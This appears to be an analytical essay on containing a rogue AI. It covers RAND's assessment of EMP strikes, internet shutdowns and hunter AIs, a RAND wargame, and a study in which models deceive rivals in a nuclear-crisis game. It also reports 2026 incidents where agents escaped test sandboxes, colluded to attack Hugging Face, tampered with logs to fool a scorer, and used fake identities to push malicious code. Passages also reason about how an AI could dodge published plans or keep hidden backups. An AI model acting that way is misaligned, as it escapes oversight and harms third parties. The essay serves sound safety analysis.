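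These replies refute the claim that chaos puts a low ceiling on skill in general, but not the narrower claim that it limits long, exact forecasts. An agent that relies on correction must keep observing and acting. One commenter notes that a chaotic system stops doing what you wanted if you lose contact with it. On this view, if an AI had to keep adjusting its influence over a person, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end that influence. Another commenter doubts that this would save us, since ordinary people manipulate each other every day without being able to predict each other's every thought.

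In another exchange under the pinball essay, one reader argues that even an unlimited intelligence, restricted to legal moves, couldn't beat an average Go player who had enough extra stones, so people could control an AI by controlling its information and equipment. Another replies that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans", and that many people are busy giving it advantages. The first reader is right about Go, and the games at queen odds suggest the same is true of chess. Whether people keep such a head start over AI depends on what companies and governments do, which neither chaos theory nor game theory can settle.

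### What a human planner can use

A planner who wants to benefit from random choice has to make the draw late and in private. If officials met in March to draw the date of a power cut, then prepared for it until June, the AI would have three months to find out the date. Even a very short delay is enough in rock-paper-scissors, where a Japanese laboratory's robot hand wins by watching the human hand with a high-speed camera and responding almost at once. Dice in a room without cameras would be safer than a computer's random-number generator, which the AI might read or alter.

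The plans in the lottery have to be good. If officials have ten plans and only one could work, a lottery will choose a useless plan nine times out of ten. A lottery helps most when several plans could work and the AI lacks the money and machines to guard against all of them. But preparing several plans means involving more people, any of whom might give the secret away.

Chaos can also help people. An AI that can't forecast events in detail has to watch and respond, so a strike that blinds it or cuts the links between its copies may do more harm than one that only destroys hardware. But copies that can restart and spread on their own don't need those links, and accidents can upset people's plans too. If a counter-plan requires forty teams to act in the same minute, it depends on forty sets of vehicles, keys and telephones, and a flat tyre could make it fail without the AI doing anything.

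Neither limit on foresight helps people find the copies. In the example with 100 sites, people gain nothing by hiding the date of the strike or choosing the targets by lottery. If investigators correctly ruled out 50 of the sites, people could strike the other 50 and be certain of destroying all ten copies. The AI would then have good reason to watch for investigators, who would probably find it much harder to hide months of searching than a lottery draw.

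## Emergency plans against a rogue AI: the RAND assessment

Many people assume that they could simply switch the AI off, which would make it unnecessary to search for hidden copies. In an interview that GB News broadcast on 3 September 2026, President Trump was asked whether AI might turn against humanity, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. He said people would always have something to stop the machines. Axios quotes him as saying, "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot.'"

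A little equipment might well stop a robot, which is one machine in one place, but an AI running on many machines can't be shut down by unplugging one of them. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. Stopping a rogue AI that had copied itself to other servers might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

A company can still stop an AI that hasn't escaped, and AI companies are building emergency controls to do so. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a system in which one AI monitors the reasoning of others and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible for ambiguous warnings because it requires a pause when staff are unsure.

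But emergency measures work only if somebody knows when to use them. Axios reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in every trial, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures may not apply to ordinary misbehaviour.

If the safeguards fail and the AI spreads, people would need a larger plan. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three of them: nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI to fight the rogue one.

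Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and that the authorities have concluded that a catastrophe is imminent. He considers only options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, deterring the AI and persuading it to stop, though he thinks all these measures probably belong in an overall strategy. Because he assesses only last-minute options, a finding that they would probably fail doesn't mean that people would lose a contest that began earlier.

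### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space sends an electromagnetic pulse towards the ground, where it creates high voltages in wires and circuits. The aim would be to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on, or enough of them to cripple it.

At full strength, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre. A one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding would cut that tenfold, to about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give less but still significant protection, and Vermeer suspects that large computing centres are among the better-shielded buildings. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

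Each explosion also produces a strong field over only a fairly small area. Working from a chart in a 2010 technical report, Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75 per cent of its peak over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so he estimates that covering an area that size would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

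Even if people had enough weapons and could deliver them, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. It could wreck the electricity grid, along with the computers and telephones that people would need for the rest of the fight. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before people did.

Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from firing back. An American attack that disabled their infrastructure would look like the start of a nuclear war unless the United States had convinced them otherwise. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. He says that if the authorities knew which machines to hit, they would probably do better to cut the power to a data centre cluster or a region.

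Vermeer's analysis suggests that the attack needs surprise, though he doesn't raise the question himself. With enough warning, an AI could put a copy in a shielded building and keep some spare machines switched off, since a device's vulnerability depends partly on whether it is running. The method of shielding is public, as the American military issued a standard for protecting equipment against these pulses in 1999.

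The risk of retaliation makes surprise very hard to achieve. The United States would have to explain its intentions to other nuclear powers before the first explosion, and an AI that had broken into their communications could learn of the attack at the same time. The gaps between detonations would also give any copies of the AI outside the first area time to react.

### Disconnecting the internet

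Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and prevent its existing copies from coordinating. People would still have to find and remove each copy, and they would have to organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer considers interfering with the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the equipment. Interfering with traffic would require the American government to gain control of nearly all the world's largest network companies at once, and many of them are abroad. Even then, automatic monitoring might detect and reverse the disruption, and a capable AI might set up its own routes.

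Disabling website names might achieve less, though it looks easier. People need the names because they can't remember long strings of numbers, but a program can store the numbers and use them directly. Vermeer calls the naming system a solution to a human problem, which an AI might not have. This is mirror-imaging again, because the planners would be removing something they themselves need.

Physical disconnection would be more robust, but Vermeer judges that nobody could cut all of the internet's connections in time. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 active exchange points, according to an Internet Society count that Vermeer cites, and companies had laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables by early 2025. Satellites and private links between large companies provide further routes. An attack on the busiest parts could slow the AI's communications considerably but would leave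 some routes open.

Losing the internet would severely harm people, because banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces all use it. Vermeer thinks the two attacks on internet systems might be feasible, at least temporarily, but that anyone relying on them would probably be underestimating a capable AI. He considers physical disconnection infeasible unless engineers first rebuild parts of the internet to make it quick.

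A shutdown depends less on surprise than a nuclear attack does, because cutting a cable stops its traffic even if the AI knew the date. But an AI that expected a shutdown could first spread more widely and give each copy instructions for working alone. People would want to deny it that time, but they could hardly prepare in secret. Vermeer says that physical disconnection would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. He raises this as a problem for feasibility, but it is just as much a problem for secrecy, because one careless message from any of those people could give the plan away.

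### Sending AI against AI

The last option is to release AI tools designed to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds, both narrow systems with little or no freedom to pursue their own aims. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

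The vermin would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally, they would have an off-switch so that people could get rid of them after the crisis. But Vermeer warns that the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it to shut them down, so he treats it as optional. Without one, people might defeat the rogue AI but be left with another program they couldn't control, although a simpler one.

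The hunter raises a harder problem because it must be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to have both, because a system that waits for permission or has strict limits on what it can do might lose to one without those restrictions. If people removed the restrictions, they would have to trust the hunter much as somebody once trusted the rogue AI.

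The best argument for the hunter is that it could start with far more computing power, so it wouldn't need surprise. A rogue AI might have to steal time on scattered machines while their owners tried to keep it out. Governments and companies could openly give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the restrictions, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable in such a fight.

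Surprise would still help, because Vermeer's argument for the vermin assumes that the rogue AI hasn't "inoculated" the machines it controls against them, which it might do if it knew they were coming. A company could hide much of the work on the hunter by training it on isolated computers and testing it against a captured copy of the rogue AI. This work is probably easier to keep secret than plans for a nuclear attack or an internet shutdown, since it involves fewer people and no foreign governments. The rogue AI could still guess that somebody was building a hunter.

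Vermeer judges AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. Nobody has built either kind of tool for this purpose, so he can't measure how well they perform. The ranking is also weak evidence of whether people could outwit a superior AI, because another AI would do most of the outwitting in this option.

He suggests using the options in layers. People might use the tools first, then shut down the internet to contain whatever survived, and keep the nuclear option as a last resort. Several layers are better than one if they fail for different reasons. But a single backup, switched off in a shielded building with no internet connection, could survive all three. The AI would need a way to restart it, such as a timer or a human helper, but it could arrange that beforehand. The AI would also learn from the first layer that people had begun to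 fight back.

### Plans that the AI can read

Vermeer's assessment is public, and anyone training an AI on text from the web may include it. He doesn't discuss the risks of publishing it. A rogue AI could learn from it which emergency measures RAND has considered and which conditions each one needs, and then try to make sure at least one condition fails for each measure.

A rogue AI would learn few new ideas from the assessment, since these options are almost as obvious as cutting the power. But it might learn which options experts consider most promising. If they favour hunters, an AI with limited resources could prepare for those first.

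Publishing a plan does the most harm when the plan relies on a particular flaw in the AI. If researchers announced that a certain input makes a rogue AI stop working, the AI could try to avoid that input. Publication does less harm to a plan that relies on physical limits, because a data centre without electricity stops whether or not the AI has read about power cuts. The AI would have to find another data centre or another source of power, and either would take resources.

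In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the enemy doesn't have the key. Emergency planners could follow the same rule by publishing the general method and keeping secret the few details that are easy to protect and change, such as the order of the targets and the time of the attack. Keeping these details secret won't help if the AI can defeat the method whatever they are.

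Publishing a plan also lets other people find mistakes in it, an advantage that the Wallfacers in *The Dark Forest* gave up. An official who devised the nuclear option alone might think mainly about the AI and forget how another nuclear power would interpret the explosions. Vermeer thanks more than a dozen colleagues and reviewers for their comments.

People might publish a false plan while preparing a real one. The Americans used a similar deception on a small scale with the water message before Midway, which worked because only a few people needed to know the truth. A false emergency plan would also mislead the power companies and foreign governments whose help the real plan would require, so deception suits a small operation better than a global one.

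The larger difficulty is that people can carry out an emergency plan quickly only if they already know it. Staff at a power company can't follow a procedure they have never seen, and a foreign government is unlikely to approve an internet shutdown that it first hears about on the day. Preparing all these people makes the response faster but also makes the plan easier for the AI to discover. Speed is probably worth more than secrecy for a plan that mainly limits what the AI can do.

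### When nobody knows who is attacking

Officials would also have to realise that they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to test how people might handle this uncertainty. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each run lasted about two hours. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

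In the first part of the exercise, a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the participants didn't know who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

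During the first part, the participants' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

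The participants considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against an AI. A wrong guess could therefore waste a few days and might also turn a necessary partner into an enemy.

This gives an AI a way to win without foreseeing any counter-plan. If it can make its attack look like a foreign government's, its opponents may prepare to fight that government instead of the AI. Sable benefits from a similar mistake about its break-ins. Smith and colleagues report no deliberate deception by the AI in their scenario, but the uncertainty still divided the participants.

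The participants suggested what they called "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These were to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They resemble the precautions that Wohlstetter recommended.

All four groups wanted to strike back once they knew the attacker was an AI, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Participants in one run added that they couldn't trust the ordinary telephones and networks they would use to organise a response, because the AI had probably compromised them. People in that situation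 would have to assume the AI could read their plans, as the Americans read Yamamoto's.

RAND wrote the scenario in advance, including how far the AI had spread, so the participants' pessimism isn't evidence that a real AI could spread that far. Nobody played the AI or adapted its moves to what the officials did, so the exercise couldn't test whether a surprise would work. It is better evidence about how people would respond. Experienced participants proposed incompatible plans and asked for tools they didn't have.

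### Smaller measures, prepared in advance

Isolating one data centre does much less harm than detonating nuclear weapons over a continent, so officials can justify it on weaker evidence. Suppose an alarm has a 4 per cent chance of being real, as in the example about warning signs before Pearl Harbor. If the response would certainly work, it is worth carrying out when it would do less than 4 per cent of the harm it would prevent. Disconnecting a few buildings for an afternoon could easily meet this test. Nuclear detonations would fail it in almost any circumstances, so officials would wait for better evidence while the AI continued to spread.

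People can therefore take local measures earlier, when an AI is most likely to be in places they know about. Companies can also rehearse these measures, which is impossible with a hundred nuclear explosions. But local measures work only on the machines people choose, so they can miss hidden copies of the AI.

The participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down only selected machines, but they doubted that the government knew which machines were at risk or could coordinate with the companies that owned them. Some wanted physical switches inside robots and other equipment, because an AI that controls the software could ignore a command to stop. Others worried about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government turn off every robot in a city would also be useful to a hostile state, or to the AI if it found a way to operate the switch.

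They also asked for trusted means of communication, a channel to China that officials set up before any crisis, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Vermeer similarly argues that earlier planning would make more options available. Governments and companies could then act together in many places at once, whereas he thinks a unilateral global action would cause enormous damage and probably fail.

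RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain their systems, and that governments help protect model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Protecting them could prevent hidden copies, which would be far easier than dealing with them afterwards.

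*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a more ambitious case. It discusses the optimistic view, from another RAND publication, that people can protect essential infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If this worked, the defences would also stop a terrorist, a hostile state or an AI company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. People wouldn't have to identify the attacker first, so hardening avoids the problem that divided the participants in Robot Insurgency. Like the formally verified software that Barak and Edelman suggest, hardening protects against whole classes of attack.

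But a well-shielded data centre with its own generators would protect a rogue AI as reliably as it protects a bank's computers. Engineers would have to make essential services robust while still leaving people able to disconnect the computers an AI might occupy. Hospitals that can work for a week without the internet would help with both, because an attack would harm them less and a deliberate shutdown would be easier to bear.

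Preparations like these are easier to justify if they have other uses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. A government that doubts a superintelligence will ever exist might still pay for backup communications because of storms, criminals and ordinary software failures. None of this requires secrecy, though an AI that reads about the backups can look for ways to attack them.

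Vermeer concludes that people should concentrate on preventing the crisis. If they have no effective way to end it, he writes, "it will be imperative that we never encounter such a crisis". He mentions AI safety research, using some AI systems to restrain others, and proposals to stop development, but he doesn't compare them. His assessment of the emergency measures is a good reason to value prevention more highly, though it can't show which kind would work.

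Prevention is also difficult. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers questioned 24 American experts in January and February 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were not very optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. Their doubts were largely about what governments would agree to do. That is a serious obstacle, but people can work on it for years and recover from failed attempts. They might not be able to do so after a rogue AI has spread.

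## How well AI systems of 2026 anticipate opponents

The AI systems of 2026 are less capable than the opponent an emergency plan would have to defeat, so surprising one of them doesn't show that people could surprise a superintelligence. But unlike Go programs, these systems reason in words about what people and other machines will do, so researchers can compare their predictions with what happened. Two incidents in July 2026 also show how much some AI agents had prepared in case people found them.

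### Predicting a rival in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how well three language models could predict an opponent that was trying to win (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model predicted its rival's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would really do. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could wait and react.

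The models received only descriptions of the possible actions, but Payne scored each one so that he could measure the errors. Nuclear posturing scored 175, a nuclear demonstration 250 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

| Model | Average error | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | Almost none |
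| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | Expected too little aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | Expected too much aggression |

Claude's record looks good, but one bad mistake can lose a game. The games averaged about 16 turns, and if Claude's worst errors came at random, it would badly underestimate its rival at least once in about 63 per cent of games that long. No people played, so the study can't show whether a person would have done better.

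The models also deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when it chose minor actions, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its rivals didn't adapt, even though they had a record of its earlier moves. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to Claude's poor control over its own escalation, but Claude's reasoning showed that it was escalating on purpose. This looks like mirror-imaging, since GPT-5.2 usually did what it said.

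The worst predictions came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four it played against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a known final turn. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. Claude inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic attack and won.

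Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. It cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which one of the game's random accidents then turned into all-out war. The prediction was badly wrong even without the accident. Payne found that the models often identified the danger and predicted restraint anyway, much as Stalin failed to act on plenty of warning in 1941.

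GPT-5.2 surprised its rivals because its behaviour changed when the deadline made defeat certain, while they were still predicting from its record. It didn't need to think further ahead than they did. People might surprise an AI in the same way. If governments had kept every data centre running through years of alarms, an AI that relied on this history might not expect them to suddenly switch everything off.

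The players in Payne's games can't keep a spare copy of themselves elsewhere, so a wrong prediction harms them more than it would harm an AI that had protected itself against that class of attack. The evidence about deadlines is also thin, because there were only a few games of each kind. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change seen with deadlines. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6 by the summer, and newer models may not make the same mistakes.

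Threats usually failed in these games. After 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from signals to strikes, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. This suggests that deterring an AI as Luo Ji deters Trisolaris could be hard, although losing a game has no consequences for a model, and it might respond differently to a real threat to its existence.

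Earlier experiments had mixed results on how well models anticipate their opponents. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were more aggressive than human experts and couldn't adjust meaningfully to different kinds of opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) studied nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The models reasoned about their opponents' strategies and how long the game might last, but OpenAI's models kept cooperating among hostile players, with disastrous results.

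### Forecasting the news

Forecasting tournaments test whether an AI can predict real-world events. Entrants give a probability for each event, such as an American state or EU country restricting the development of data centres, and earn points for accuracy.

Scoring rules for probabilities reward confidence only when it is justified. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. If an event happens, a forecast of 90 per cent has a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 60 per cent has a penalty of 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36.

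In February, the forecasting company Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the company's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth, while humans came third and fourth.

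Other results agree with the tournament's, which could have been luck on its own. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on its own changing set of questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen judges that AI is now close to human performance. But he compares the tournament successes to exhibition results, because they aren't strict head-to-head contests.

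The main advantage of 2026 AI systems is how much they can read. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled forecaster a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If several governments secretly prepared a power cut, they would probably leave traces in equipment orders, officials' travel and local news. An AI might be able to read all of that material, which no human analyst could do.

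Tournament questions, such as where the Pope will travel, are easier in one respect than predicting a counter-plan, because officials preparing one would try to hide it and perhaps plant false evidence. The AI systems are also sometimes overconfident, sometimes misapply probability, and can't read some web pages that people can.

An AI in a conflict would also have to predict how people would respond to its own actions, such as whether anyone would notice if it put a copy of itself on a second site. This is a conditional question, about what will happen if something else happens first. AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described the results. Experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement and thought that AIs were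 still behind the best superforecasters. Current systems may therefore be better at predicting the news than at planning against people, though nobody has published an up-to-date measurement of the difference.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Its agents were supposed to work separately in sealed environments, but hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which published its own account on the same day as theirs.

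Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't do. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them found that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

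Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and disqualify cheats. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind. The agents could have had perfect scores by handing in the answers they already had.

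The agents thought ahead about who would check their work and what the checker would look for, and they prepared for it. But this opponent didn't exist. Their mistake resembles that of a player in the guessing game who chooses 0 on the assumption that everyone else is perfectly logical. People could try to exploit this tendency by letting a rogue AI believe in defences they hadn't built, but the AI might do a lot of harm while trying to get past them. In this case, the agents harmed another company while preparing for a check that nobody was making.

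The agents had also prepared for some kinds of interruption. Their environments sometimes reset without warning, so they built automatic logs to report the resets. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. These precautions covered ordinary technical failures, which the agents had experienced before.

The agents don't seem to have planned for people finding them. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. This was very unlikely to be a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until eight days later. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One thought the error message meant the service was overloaded and decided to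 wait. Another posted on the message board that a stolen credential had stopped working.

Some agents tampered with the records of their actions, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read was always about fooling the scorer. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

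The two investigations differ on how well the tampering worked. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and all of these fakes were small tests. They can't rule out subtler fakes, because there was too much material for people to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

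### How people noticed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw both happening |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during a test | Staff investigated an alert and decided that the test needn't stop |
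| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Staff took it offline, replaced it and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running |
| 19–20 July | Regained administrator access inside OpenAI | Staff followed up an alert, ended the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face |

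Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) highlights how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected, and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to the attack.

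The claim that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach is plausible, but an earlier alarm might not have prevented it. Two weeks before the breach, staff received an alarm, correctly traced it to the agents, and let the test continue. The company's new rule that staff must pause the activity when unsure addresses this problem more directly than better detection does.

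Shutting everything down took longer than the first response. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 collections of files that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, they reported having shut down every system using the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Searching for a rogue AI on other people's machines would be much harder, because OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own models, which weren't trying to hide.

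On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents do not seem to have left the keys there as a backup. An AI could therefore recover from an attack using things it had never set aside for that purpose.

### The maintainer who refused

Two weeks after Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people. AISI had given them internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

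In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this one tried to deceive people and responded when they became suspicious, but it still failed when the maintainer said no. The maintainer didn't need to predict anything about the agent or know that it was an AI, because the project already required somebody to review new code. That requirement protects against a whole class of attacks, whoever makes them.

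On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A tired maintainer might have approved the code, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

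AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was part of the test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it knew was real.

### Caught, and caught unprepared

These incidents give some support to the view that humans could stop a rogue AI. A single maintainer defeated an elaborate deception without doing anything especially clever. Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running, and some of them were slow to realize that people had found them. A surprise attack would depend on that kind of failure. But most of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped by then, so Hugging Face did not have to lock out the whole group at its most active.

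The known cases were poor preparation for a harder opponent. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, so they had little reason to plan for a conflict with people. Their failure to prepare doesn't show that an AI with a lasting reason to avoid shutdown would fail to prepare. We also know about these agents because people caught them. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, and until it and others have finished, we can't tell from the known cases how often people catch such agents.

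The people involved were surprised first, and more seriously. OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages in May but restarted its tests in July without its incident-response leaders understanding what the message board meant. AISI admits that it didn't revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR and Redwood investigators calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and speculates that it might be the last one we get. The incident has already led OpenAI to change how it works.

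OpenAI is adding tripwires that use deception, so that an agent that goes where it shouldn't may set off an alarm. Research listed by 80,000 Hours suggests that models sometimes realise they are being tested, and a surprise test or a hidden tripwire works only if the model can't tell it from the real thing. OpenAI has announced the tripwires, so future models may read about them. But it hasn't said where they are, and an agent that knows only that some exist would have to treat every unguarded file as a possible trap.
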